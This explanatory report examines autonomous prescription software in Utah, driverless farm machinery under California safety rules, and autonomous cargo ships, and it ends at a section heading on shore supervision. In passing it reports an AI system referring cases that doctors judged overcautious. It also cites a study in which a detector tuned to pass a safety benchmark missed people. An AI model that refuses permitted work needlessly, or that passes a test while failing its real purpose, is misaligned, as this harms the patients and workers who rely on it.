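Doctronic cites 99.2% agreement between its software and clinicians. That figure comes from a study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals, and the company's two founders helped write the study. In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81% of the time.

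TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

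Doctronic also cites a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains is the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed a case when the first wanted more information. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and both doctors would question about 22. About 87 other patients would wait for a physician, who would then decide that the referral had been unnecessary.

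A second doctor's approval doesn't prove that the first was wrong to hesitate. Both doctors also relied on information the chatbot had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, neither would know, and the case would count as agreement. The retinal trial avoided this problem by having specialists grade better images of the same eyes. In an equivalent test in Utah, a clinician with the full medical record would interview the patient separately before seeing the chatbot's decision.

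The figures for January to September are less encouraging. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the company's reports to the state, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctors flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns, and in those cases both reviewers disagreed with the software.

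The thirteen cases make up more than 2% of the reviewed renewals, if those were the fewer than 600 that the AI completed. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and these figures don't show that the renewals injured anyone. But these cases matter most once doctors stop checking renewals beforehand. A doctor who reviews a renewal a week later can still telephone the patient, but the patient may already have taken a week's tablets.

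If about three-quarters of requests end without a renewal by the AI, many patients aren't getting the quick service that the founders describe. They may have given up, failed an early check or needed a physician. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, though it had heard anecdotally that patients liked the multilingual service and round-the-clock access. The state has since begun an independent review of the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians.

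### Laboratory results the software doesn't see

Lisinopril can affect the kidneys and raise potassium to dangerous levels, so doctors check the blood of people who take it. The chatbot can ask the woman whether she has had a blood test, but it can't look up the result in the Surescripts record, which lists the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed.

Jaiswal and colleagues' central criticism, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, was that nothing in the public documents shows that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). A patient who feels well and answers every question honestly may still have failing kidneys, and telling the software to be cautious will not help if it has no sign of a problem.

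The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already considered this objection in May, when it pointed out in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of requests with limited review, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose records they lack, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills using only the pharmacy's own file. Requiring a full medical record would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

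This is a fair account of how medicine often works, but the officials conceded that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's patients also have long-term illnesses, where changes over time matter most.

The memorandum's reassurance about the drug list is weaker. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, another listed drug, should have a recent blood test on file.

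As a compromise, the officials required Doctronic to recommend that patients either let it retrieve their medical records or have a free video appointment. Patients who declined could still get their renewal, but Doctronic had to record their reason.

The proposals were stricter for riskier drugs. The office wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing a blood thinner, the chatbot would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send any patient who answered yes to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The questions would identify some of the patients with new stomach ulcers whom Alan Smith of the medical board worries about. The laboratory requirement matters more because it doesn't depend on the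 patient noticing anything.

### Who answers for a medical error

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to the licensing board or sue the doctor, whose insurer will usually pay any damages. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal spreads responsibility among five parties, each of which could reasonably blame another: the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state agency, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

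The patient's usual doctor may not know about the prescription renewal in time to object. Zach Boyd of the state's AI office told the medical board that individual physicians couldn't opt out because the service deals directly with consumers, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Injured patients keep any existing legal remedies. In the May memorandum, however, officials objected to two clauses in the company's terms of service. One stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the other capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient paying $4 a renewal, the cap would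 almost always be $200.

The officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. They reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to a malpractice claim. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described a cap on damages and compulsory private arbitration, though they may have read the terms before any revision. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce such terms against an injured patient. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability.

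Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for its retinal test's diagnoses when clinics use the product as directed. That promise is easier to make for a test with two possible results and a published error rate than for a prescription renewal. If a renewal injures a patient, the patient, the company providing the renewal and the original prescriber might all dispute whether the cause was a bad question, an incomplete answer or a dose that was wrong from the start. A regulator could still require that company to pay the patient first and then recover the money from anyone else at fault.

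### New firms and first prescriptions

Utah approved pilots by three more companies in October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreements, describes what each system may do. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to assign diagnoses and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists will review the plans in the first stage.

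Nolla Health goes further, because its software is allowed to write a patient's first prescription. The patient photographs their face from five angles and enters their medical history. The software grades the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy under a clinician's name, though no clinician wrote it. It may choose from only eight topical treatments, such as creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

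Starting treatment requires a new diagnosis, while renewing a prescription relies on one a doctor has already made. However, the likely side effects of an acne cream are redness, dryness and peeling, which the patient can see. A mistake with a blood thinner may show no sign until the patient bleeds. The state has therefore let Nolla's software make a larger decision than Doctronic's, but one that would do less harm if wrong.

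The Nolla agreement also improves on the earlier one. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. To move to a later stage, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a condition that should rule out the drug or send the patient to a physician. These requirements make it clear when the company has failed, which is hard to establish when an agreement names measurements but no passing score. However, the first 100 patients are too few to reveal a rare error.

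Nolla met the medical licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These steps address the board's complaint that the state left it out of the Doctronic pilot. The state also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list after the criticism.

Two large hospital groups, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements to test AI tools and share their findings with the state. At the announcement, covered in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain said he expects up to 40% of today's clinicians to retire by 2035. His counterpart at the university, Jim Hotaling, still spoke of keeping "a human in the loop". Hospitals have an advantage over Doctronic because they already hold their patients' laboratory results.

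### Insulin doses and the federal route

UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, adjusts insulin doses. Neither Doctronic nor August AI may change the dose of any drug. People with type 2 diabetes who start on long-acting insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it in small steps until their morning blood sugar reaches a target. This can take months if each step has to wait for an appointment. With UpDoc, a clinician prescribes the insulin and the plan for adjusting it. The patient reports blood sugar readings in conversation with a language model, and the software sets the next dose under that plan.

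Nayak and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier voice assistant for the same job in a trial of 32 adults. Half of those who used it reached their best dose within 15 days, while most of the comparison group hadn't after eight weeks. The trial was too small to show much about rare dangers, such as the assistant recording "one-eighty" when a patient says "one-eighteen". A wrong reading can produce a wrong dose even if the arithmetic is correct, and too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness within hours.

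But the next day's blood sugar reading will show whether an insulin dose was too high or too low, and the plan can limit the size of each dose change. Doctronic's software makes a less dramatic decision about lisinopril, but a mistake may go unnoticed until the patient's next blood test, perhaps a year later.

Unlike the Utah pilots, UpDoc also has the FDA's permission. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor who wrote about the Doctronic pilot with two colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine, says the software may be a medical device that needs FDA review before release, and that the federal statute requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorise a refill. She told Technology Networks (*Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*) that the pilot might be breaking the law, though the FDA had taken no action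 against it.

Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions. Its sponsors apparently thought the law needed to change, but the bill doesn't settle what current law means.

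In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that neither route suits software of this kind. The FDA's rules work well for a program with one measurable task, such as reading a scan, but a language model can interpret a test, advise on a disease and suggest a dose. Bressman would license such systems much as states license doctors, with common national standards, tests of competence before practice and monitoring afterwards. He wrote in April that the FDA had yet to authorise any generative AI model, although UpDoc already had its clearance. That clearance is consistent with his argument, because UpDoc's device does a single job and follows a clinician's plan. A general AI doctor would be much harder to test in the same way.

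### What companies and governments expect next

The next change in Utah will probably be to end prior review for some renewals. In July, Doctronic was already expecting this. The company's agreement ran for 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to a year, so the state must decide by late 2027 whether to change its law, write a new agreement or end the experiment. Nolla's pilot runs until October 2027, and the state could renew it for two more years.

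Doctronic wants to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 medicines that treat diabetes and obesity, once it has shown that the system is safe. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had talked to regulators in Arizona, and he named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar schemes. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without facing the scrutiny it had at the start. Expanding the drug list would be a good test of whether this happens. The company left injectable drugs out for safety, so evidence from blood pressure tablets shouldn't be enough to admit them.

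How autonomous medical software is paid for may matter as much as whether it is permitted. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, proposed a separate payment category for medical software. Automated retinal tests would move into it in 2027. Lawyers at Holland & Knight point out that software costs a lot to develop but very little to run each additional time, so a fee for each use could encourage clinics to test people who don't need it.

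The British government has announced EDITH, a breast-screening trial with nearly 700,000 women, to test whether one radiologist using AI can do the work of two. As in the MASAI trial, a person would still read the scans.

The most ambitious plan is ADVOCATE, a programme launched in early 2026 by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds risky medical research for the US government. It aims to build AI agents that care for people with cardiovascular disease around the clock, and to win FDA authorisation for them, which will take several years. Such an agent would have to detect that a patient with heart failure is gaining weight from retained fluid, find the cause, and decide whether to adjust a medicine or send the patient to hospital. The programme also includes a second AI system to supervise the first, and clinicians would oversee both.

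## Driverless machines on farms

A driverless tractor that doesn't stop for a worker can kill at once, whereas a mistaken prescription may take months to do harm. Makers have therefore started mostly with jobs in fields where nobody else is working, or with machines light and slow enough to do less damage.

### Jobs that machines do without a driver

John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, introduced a driverless tractor for tillage in January 2022. Mistakes in tillage do little harm, because there is no crop to damage and the farmer can till a bad strip again. In January 2025 Deere announced a second generation of the equipment, with 16 cameras around the tractor, and a version for orchards that pulls a sprayer between the trees. The company aims to have a driverless system for growing corn and soybeans by 2030. That is harder because the system must also plant and harvest,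 and a planter that misses a row leaves a gap for the whole season.

Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* describes Case IH's Trident 5550, which spreads fertiliser, as the industry's first autonomous spreader. Agtonomy, a Californian company, adds sensors and software to machines built by other companies, including Kubota and Bobcat, so that they can mow, spray and control weeds in vineyards and orchards without a driver. FarmDroid, a Danish robot, records where it sows each seed and later hoes around those spots.

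The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that six Thorvald robots, made by Saga Robotics, were working at night in 200 acres of organic vineyard in northern California. Each weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth of the weight of a tractor and spray rig. The robots carry ultraviolet lamps that damage the DNA of mildew on the vines, so the grower does not have to spray sulphur. Nobody rides on the robots, but a person in the field controls them.

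The Burro is a wheeled carrier that hauls fruit away from the pickers, so it has to work among people. Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* shows one on display in a model vineyard at a 2024 California farm show.

Few farmers have long experience with these machines. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* reports at least 47 manufacturers and just over 500 autonomous machines in use across 40 countries in 2023. Together the machines had worked about 350,000 hours, an average of roughly 700 hours each.

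### How a driverless tractor works

The farmer first records the field's boundary, usually by driving around it, and marks fixed hazards such as ponds and power poles. Software then plans passes that cover the field. An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several feet, which is too much for following rows. A base station at a surveyed spot nearby can measure that error and broadcast a correction, which lets the tractor calculate its position to within about an inch. Farmers have used this kind of steering for more than twenty years with a driver in the seat.

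The driver also had to watch for people, animals and fallen branches. A driverless tractor does this with cameras, lidar or both. Two cameras mounted a little apart photograph an object from slightly different angles, and software calculates its distance from the difference between the images. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A program trained on many labelled pictures then classifies each part of the scene as ground, crop, sky or obstacle. The tractor stops if there is an obstacle in its path.

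In a typical design, the tractor then sends a picture to the farmer or a remote supervisor, who tells it to carry on if the obstacle is a tumbleweed; if it is a log, somebody has to go and move it. But, as with the X-ray program, a person sees only the cases that the software refers. If the software classifies a crouching worker as part of the crop, the tractor keeps going and nobody receives a picture.

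The software has to detect people early enough for the tractor to brake. Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, once proposed a rule that a driverless tractor must stop completely before anyone comes within seven feet of it. A tractor covers about seven feet in a second at five miles an hour, and nearly 18 feet in a second at 12 miles an hour. Seven feet is also a small margin for a large tractor, because its tillage tools can stick out more than seven feet on each side.

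Farms are difficult places to run driverless machines. Dust hides people from cameras and reflects laser pulses, so lidar may register a cloud of it as a solid object. A tractor tilling dry soil raises dust, which the wind can blow ahead of the tractor. Tall crops can hide a person completely, and a mower can't treat every plant as an obstacle because it has to drive into the grass. When a tractor comes over a rise, its cameras may point at the sky, and on the way down a heavy load makes it slower to stop. Branches overhead can block the satellite signal, which is one reason Deere adds lidar to its orchard tractor.

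Crouching workers are harder to detect than standing ones because they are smaller, leaves often cover part of them, and they probably appear in fewer training images. Designers can make the tractor stop for anything doubtful, but a supervisor who has dismissed fifty alerts caused by tumbleweeds may also dismiss one caused by a person.

### California's rule and Monarch's trial

A California rule dating from May 1977 requires all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*). The operator of a machine that follows a furrow may be on the ground instead, but only if the machine travels at two miles an hour or less and the operator stays within ten feet of the controls with a good view of any workers nearby. Tim Bucher, who runs Agtonomy,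 told the Western Livestock Journal that his company operates freely in every other state.

Agri-Pulse reports that the state wrote the rule to protect workers from driverless tomato harvesters, which steered by following furrows. The rule's authors therefore had driverless machines in mind, though not machines that could detect a person. Farm groups are only partly right when they argue, as they often do, that the rule is out of date because its authors could not have imagined driverless tractors.

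In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a trade group, asked the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to change this rule. The seven-member board sets the rules that Cal/OSHA enforces. It refused the request in May 2019, after Cal/OSHA found very little research on the safety of such machines.

After about two years of discussion, Cal/OSHA granted Monarch a temporary experimental variance, an exemption that allowed a five-year trial on two farms. In December 2021, Monarch also asked the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to change the rule for everyone. According to the board's decision, Monarch proposed that the technology work for its first 500 hours, or its first year, with an operator on the tractor. It would then work another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board but with an operator on site who received an alert whenever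 the tractor detected an obstacle. The tractors would have emergency stop buttons on both sides and the rear, and signs would warn people at every entrance to the field.

The proposal mentioned three stages but described only two, so it left unclear who would watch the tractor after the first thousand hours. It also allowed the technology to advance only if there had been no close calls. This condition gives the company and the farms using its tractors a reason not to record one.

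At the board's hearing in June 2022, Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, said the tractors had worked more than 1,300 hours with no accidents, injuries or close calls, Agri-Pulse reported. Cal/OSHA considered the data too limited to show that the tractor was as safe as a human operator, and 1,300 hours is very little when serious accidents are rare. Several board members also distrusted the record because neither farm had a union to protect workers who reported hazards. The lack of a union matters more for close calls than for injuries, because a close call usually goes unrecorded unless a worker reports it.

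The board refused the petition, although three members voted for it. Its staff had recommended an advisory committee to discuss matters such as emergency stops, detection benchmarks, sensor maintenance and protection against tampering, but the board decided to wait for the results of Monarch's trial. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, warned at the hearing that some kinds of accident would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions. A trial on two farms was unlikely to reveal them. Vougioukas also complained that the trial had no clear criteria for moving to wider use, so even a perfect record might not have led to a new rule.

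### Empty fields and four options

Cal/OSHA dropped its blanket opposition to driverless tractors in August 2024. According to Agri-Pulse, the agency told the board in a memo that farmers could use them if no workers were in the zone of danger, which in practice means an empty field.

It is unclear how this applies to light robots. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that the Thorvalds' night work fits the empty-field case, but Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed that. The person who controls the robots is also in the field, so "empty" may have to mean that no one else is there.

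In November 2024 the board agreed to the advisory committee it had turned down two years earlier. Agri-Pulse counted 26 members, from unions, manufacturers, farms, universities and state agencies. They met three times in 2025, and Agtonomy demonstrated its driverless system for them in Salinas. Staff then gave the board four options:

1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields where people are working.
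2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer while a company tests its machine, loosely following the state's rules for driverless cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve every driverless machine before commercial use, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule, and let companies keep applying for variances one at a time.

The first option would suit a Thorvald but few tractors. *Flash Report*, from the trade publication Cal-OSHA Reporter, objects that commercial machines travel at 8 to 12 miles an hour and that farms in other states already use equipment far beyond the proposed limits. Still, physics gives a good reason to treat light machines differently. A moving machine's energy rises in proportion to its weight and to the square of its speed, so a tractor ten times as heavy as a Thorvald and moving twice as fast has forty times the energy.

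Makers dislike the second option because it could take so long. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) estimates that approval under rules like those for cars could take close to a decade. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* reports that the state's newest road rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver for a light vehicle, then another 50,000 without one. A tractor working at five miles an hour would need 10,000 hours for each stage. But the state could count hours or acres instead of miles, and Monarch had itself proposed testing in stages. The time required is therefore a good reason to set different numbers for farms, but only a weak reason to skip the stages.

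Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers told the board that the third option would overwhelm Cal/OSHA with applications from dozens of manufacturers. He wanted an interim period in which driverless machines could work while the state gathered its own data. Several farm groups preferred the fourth option, along with better use of existing tools. By late 2025, however, only Monarch had been through the variance process. Agtonomy had applied that January.

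AEM says that on 20 November 2025 the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and asked for a faster solution. That may overstate what happened, because the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *November 2025 Agenda* (2025) lists the item only as a committee update, and the board's chair, Joe Alioto, said the report was purely informational.

The day before that meeting, Monarch filed notices that it was laying off 97 workers, effective immediately. According to the Mendocino Voice, they were the company's whole workforce, and Monarch had collapsed. The board had been counting on Monarch's trial alone for its evidence. Miiller said the collapse changed nothing, because the existing rule already made it impossible to collect the data the unions wanted.

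California's legislature came close to allowing driverless farm machines throughout the state in August 2026, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026). Farm employers and legislative leaders had agreed on language that would allow the machines and require users to report injuries, incidents and any workers displaced by them. The legislature passed the bill on 31 August without that language. The bureau, which wanted it included, blames opposition from labour.

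The 1977 rule is therefore still in effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a new stakeholder meeting on driverless farm equipment for 1 December 2026, but doesn't yet identify which sections of the safety code might change.

### Drivers and the workers around them

Farm groups worry mostly about the people who would otherwise operate the machines, while unions worry mostly about people on foot, who may lose a driver who would have noticed them. Besides the farm groups' argument about rollovers, the board heard from Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on California's Central Coast, that machines that spray by themselves keep people out of protective suits and away from possible exposure.

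The case for removing the driver is strongest in an empty field, where doing so leaves nobody for the machine to hurt, and the 2024 memo already allows this. The dispute is over fields that people and machines share, such as a vineyard at harvest. Removing one driver from danger there could raise or lower the risk to a dozen pickers, depending on whether the software notices people more reliably than a driver, who may be tired or looking back at the plough.

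Agri-Pulse listed some of the failures that worry labour groups: a lost connection, a hacker, a broken sensor, eight tractors stopping at once for unknown reasons, an operator who needs the toilet. Designers can handle a lost connection by making the tractor stop. A broken sensor is more dangerous, because the software has to detect the fault and not treat a blank picture as clear ground. Eight tractors stopping at once is mainly a problem for their supervisor.

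Both sides have argued over car crashes because they lack figures for farms. At the 2022 hearing, labour advocates and two board members cited a federal count of 367 crashes in nine months involving driver-assistance systems. Miiller called the count irrelevant to tractors, and the head of the agency that published it urged caution in drawing conclusions. A crash count means little without the distance driven, and cars on motorways rarely encounter crouching workers, whereas tractors on farms may.

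### Why injury data barely exist

The advisory committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, in California or abroad. According to Agri-Pulse, this is largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

Calculating an injury rate also requires the number of hours worked, which local officials often can't supply. Godwin's office doesn't register or inspect the machines, and the commissioner can confidently identify only one deployment in Mendocino County, the Thorvald trial. The 2023 worldwide count gives hours of use but doesn't include injuries.

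Regulators want a safety record before they allow driverless machines near people, but the machines have to work near people to produce one. John Shutske, a farm-safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called this problem "chicken & egg" in a presentation to the committee. Miiller described the same impasse to The Mendocino Voice, adding that unions wanted data from Californian workplaces in particular. Their request is reasonable, because a tractor that works safely in a flat Midwestern cornfield may fail to detect a picker under a vine on a hillside.

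The impasse still leaves some ways to gather safety evidence. A maker can place dummies in an empty Californian vineyard, some of them crouching and half-hidden by leaves, and count how many the tractor detects. This endangers nobody, and the memo appears to allow it. Shutske recommends recording what a system's sensors detect over several seasons and how its safety components perform. Shutske and other safety experts also want recorders that log near misses automatically, which would help when workers are afraid to report them. The cheapest improvement would be to add a box to accident forms to show whether the tractor had a driver.

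Such tests would measure how well a machine detects people, but not how often it injures them in ordinary use. People walk into crop rows without warning, and they may become less careful around a machine that has always stopped for them.

### What standards require of a supervisor

ISO 18497, a voluntary international standard, covers the safety of autonomous farm machines. California's board staff noted that the 2018 edition contained definitions, general principles and requirements but no specific benchmarks, so makers could meet it while supervising their machines in quite different ways. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization replaced that edition with four parts covering design, obstacle protection, operating zones and testing.

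A specific benchmark can also mislead. A draft of the 2018 edition defined a barrel-shaped object that a machine should reliably detect. Steen and colleagues (2016), in *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, trained an image-recognition program to find that object. In row crops, 99.9% of its detections were correct, yet it did not detect people in the same pictures. The researchers designed the program to make this point, but a careless maker could build a similar system by training it too narrowly for the test.

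From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines either to work inside an enclosed zone or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Ordinary tractors come mostly under separate EU approval rules, so the regulation matters more for field robots.

Its supervision requirements are more detailed than those in any of California's four options. If a machine has a supervisor, that person must have a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and where, and must be alerted when a danger arises or is about to arise. The supervisor may start or stop the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen. California's rule instead requires the operator to be at the controls, or within ten feet of them for a slow machine in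 a furrow.

The European regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a deadline for responding to an alert. A farmer driving another tractor two fields away might have the required view on a phone and not look at it for several minutes. The regulation does require that the machine cannot operate when its supervisory system is inactive. This is fairly easy to arrange on a farm, because a robot that loses contact with its supervisor can usually stop where it is.

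## Crewless and remotely controlled cargo ships

A loaded cargo ship that loses contact with its supervisor needs much more distance to stop than a field robot does, and once stopped it may drift aground or block another vessel's path. This is partly why the best-known autonomous cargo ships still carry people.

### Who is aboard today

The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* takes fertiliser about 12 kilometres from a factory in Porsgrunn, in southern Norway, to the port of Brevik. It holds up to 120 containers and should replace around 40,000 lorry journeys a year, according to The News International's *First electric autonomous cargo ship launched in Norway*. When the owner unveiled the ship in 2021, Kongsberg, which developed its technology, expected it to be certified as autonomous after a two-year trial. Progress has been slower. According to a later, undated account from Kongsberg,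 the crew has been cut from five to three, with a cut to two planned, and the law still requires people on the bridge at all times.

ASKO, a Norwegian grocery company, has two electric ships, *Marit* and *Therese*, which cross the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. *Marit*'s builders designed it to cross without a crew. But in mid-2026, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that two people who could take control were still aboard while the ship awaited final approval.

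Staff in Horten watch all three ships from a remote operations centre owned by Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly received approval to operate one ship from shore in July 2025, moved to two ships per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, the operator ashore worked with bridge teams on every ship. The ships carry cargo commercially, but shore supervision of all three is on trial, with crews as a backup. As in Monarch's trial, a good safety record will partly reflect the people on board.

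Some smaller non-cargo vessels already work with nobody aboard. In October 2025 the Norwegian authorities allowed *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, to operate without a support ship, according to Offshore Engineer's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (2025).

Japan has certified much larger ships. The 173-metre *Hokuren Maru No. 2* carries lorries loaded with raw milk and other farm produce between Kushiro, in Hokkaido, and Hitachi, north of Tokyo. The route is foggy, rough and busy with fishing boats. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reported that the ship passed its final inspection in February and may now navigate autonomously on commercial voyages. It was the third ship to qualify under MEGURI 2040, a Nippon Foundation project which aims to have half of Japan's domestic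 vessels operating unmanned by 2040. The first was a passenger and vehicle ferry, in December 2025. The project has also developed a container ship, *Genbu*, for autonomous operation.

The certificate covers navigation and doesn't mean the ship sails without a crew. One of the project's aims is to lighten seafarers' workload. In the first tests, the navigation system operated for an average of 96% of the time at sea. On a 20-hour passage, the other 4% would be 48 minutes, and it matters whether those minutes fall in open water or among fishing boats.

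China's *Zhi Fei*, which began carrying containers from Qingdao in 2022, was the first ship to complete an entire container voyage autonomously, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). One such voyage does not establish that the ship can run a regular service without a crew.

Other companies, including Avikus, part of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, sell similar software as an aid for ships with full crews. In 2022 Avikus's system steered the gas carrier *Prism Courage* for about half of a voyage from Texas to South Korea, with officers on watch. In a demonstration at Rotterdam, the inland container vessel *Letitia* left its berth, sailed through port traffic and docked by itself. The companies behind the Rotterdam trial are now putting parts of the system into products that leave the skipper responsible and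 able to intervene at any time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*.

### From radar echo to change of course

An autonomous navigation system must first detect and identify what is around the ship. Radar measures the distance and direction of objects even in darkness and fog, but waves and rain can hide a small boat. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), though many small boats don't carry it and crews sometimes enter the wrong details. Cameras can distinguish a ferry from a fishing boat, but not in thick fog.

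Sensor fusion combines these reports into one picture. Suppose the radar shows an echo two miles ahead, an AIS message gives a position 100 metres from it, and a camera shows a ferry in the same direction. The software has to identify these as one ferry, not three vessels. It gives more weight to the sensors most accurate in the conditions, and updates the ferry's position and speed every few seconds. Some scenes are misleading even when every sensor works. A tug and the barge behind it look like two vessels with open water between them, and a ship that steers for the gap will hit the towline.

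The software then predicts how close each vessel will come. If r is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, the two will be closest after a time t = −(r · v) / |v|². If they would pass too close, the software compares possible changes of course and speed. It rejects those that break the collision rules or lead into shallow water or another vessel's path, and sends the best remaining option to the rudder and engines.

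### A crossing encounter

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) of 1972 were written for officers on a bridge, and some of them require judgement.

Suppose a crewless cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). Another vessel, ahead and to the left, is heading east at the same speed, and each is four nautical miles from the point where their paths cross. The formula gives 20 minutes until they are closest, at a distance of zero, so they will collide unless one changes course or speed.

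When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must give way. Here that is the eastbound vessel. The cargo ship must keep its course and speed so the other vessel can predict where it will be. If the cargo ship slowed down just as the other turned right to pass behind it, they could still collide.

After ten minutes the vessels are 2.8 miles apart and the eastbound one hasn't turned. The rules allow the cargo ship to act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other isn't taking proper action, and require it to act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. They don't specify a distance or time for either. An officer would consider how quickly the other vessel can turn and whether anyone aboard seems to be paying attention, but a programmer has to convert that judgement into thresholds. Software that acts with eight minutes left may turn just as the other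 vessel does, while software that waits until two minutes are left may have no room to correct a mistake.

If the eastbound vessel is a trawler with its nets out, the cargo ship must give way instead, and do so early. By day a trawler displays two black cones joined at their points. The software must recognise that shape in a camera image, or rely on an AIS status that the skipper may have forgotten to change. If it classifies the trawler as an ordinary ship, neither vessel will give way.

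The trawler's skipper might call on the radio, or sound five short blasts to signal doubt about what the cargo ship is doing. The Maritime Executive reported that most autonomous navigation systems can't yet evaluate sounds or radio calls. An officer ashore could answer the call if the link works and they aren't busy with another ship. An officer on the bridge could answer too, though bridge officers also get tired and distracted.

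### Watching from shore and losing the link

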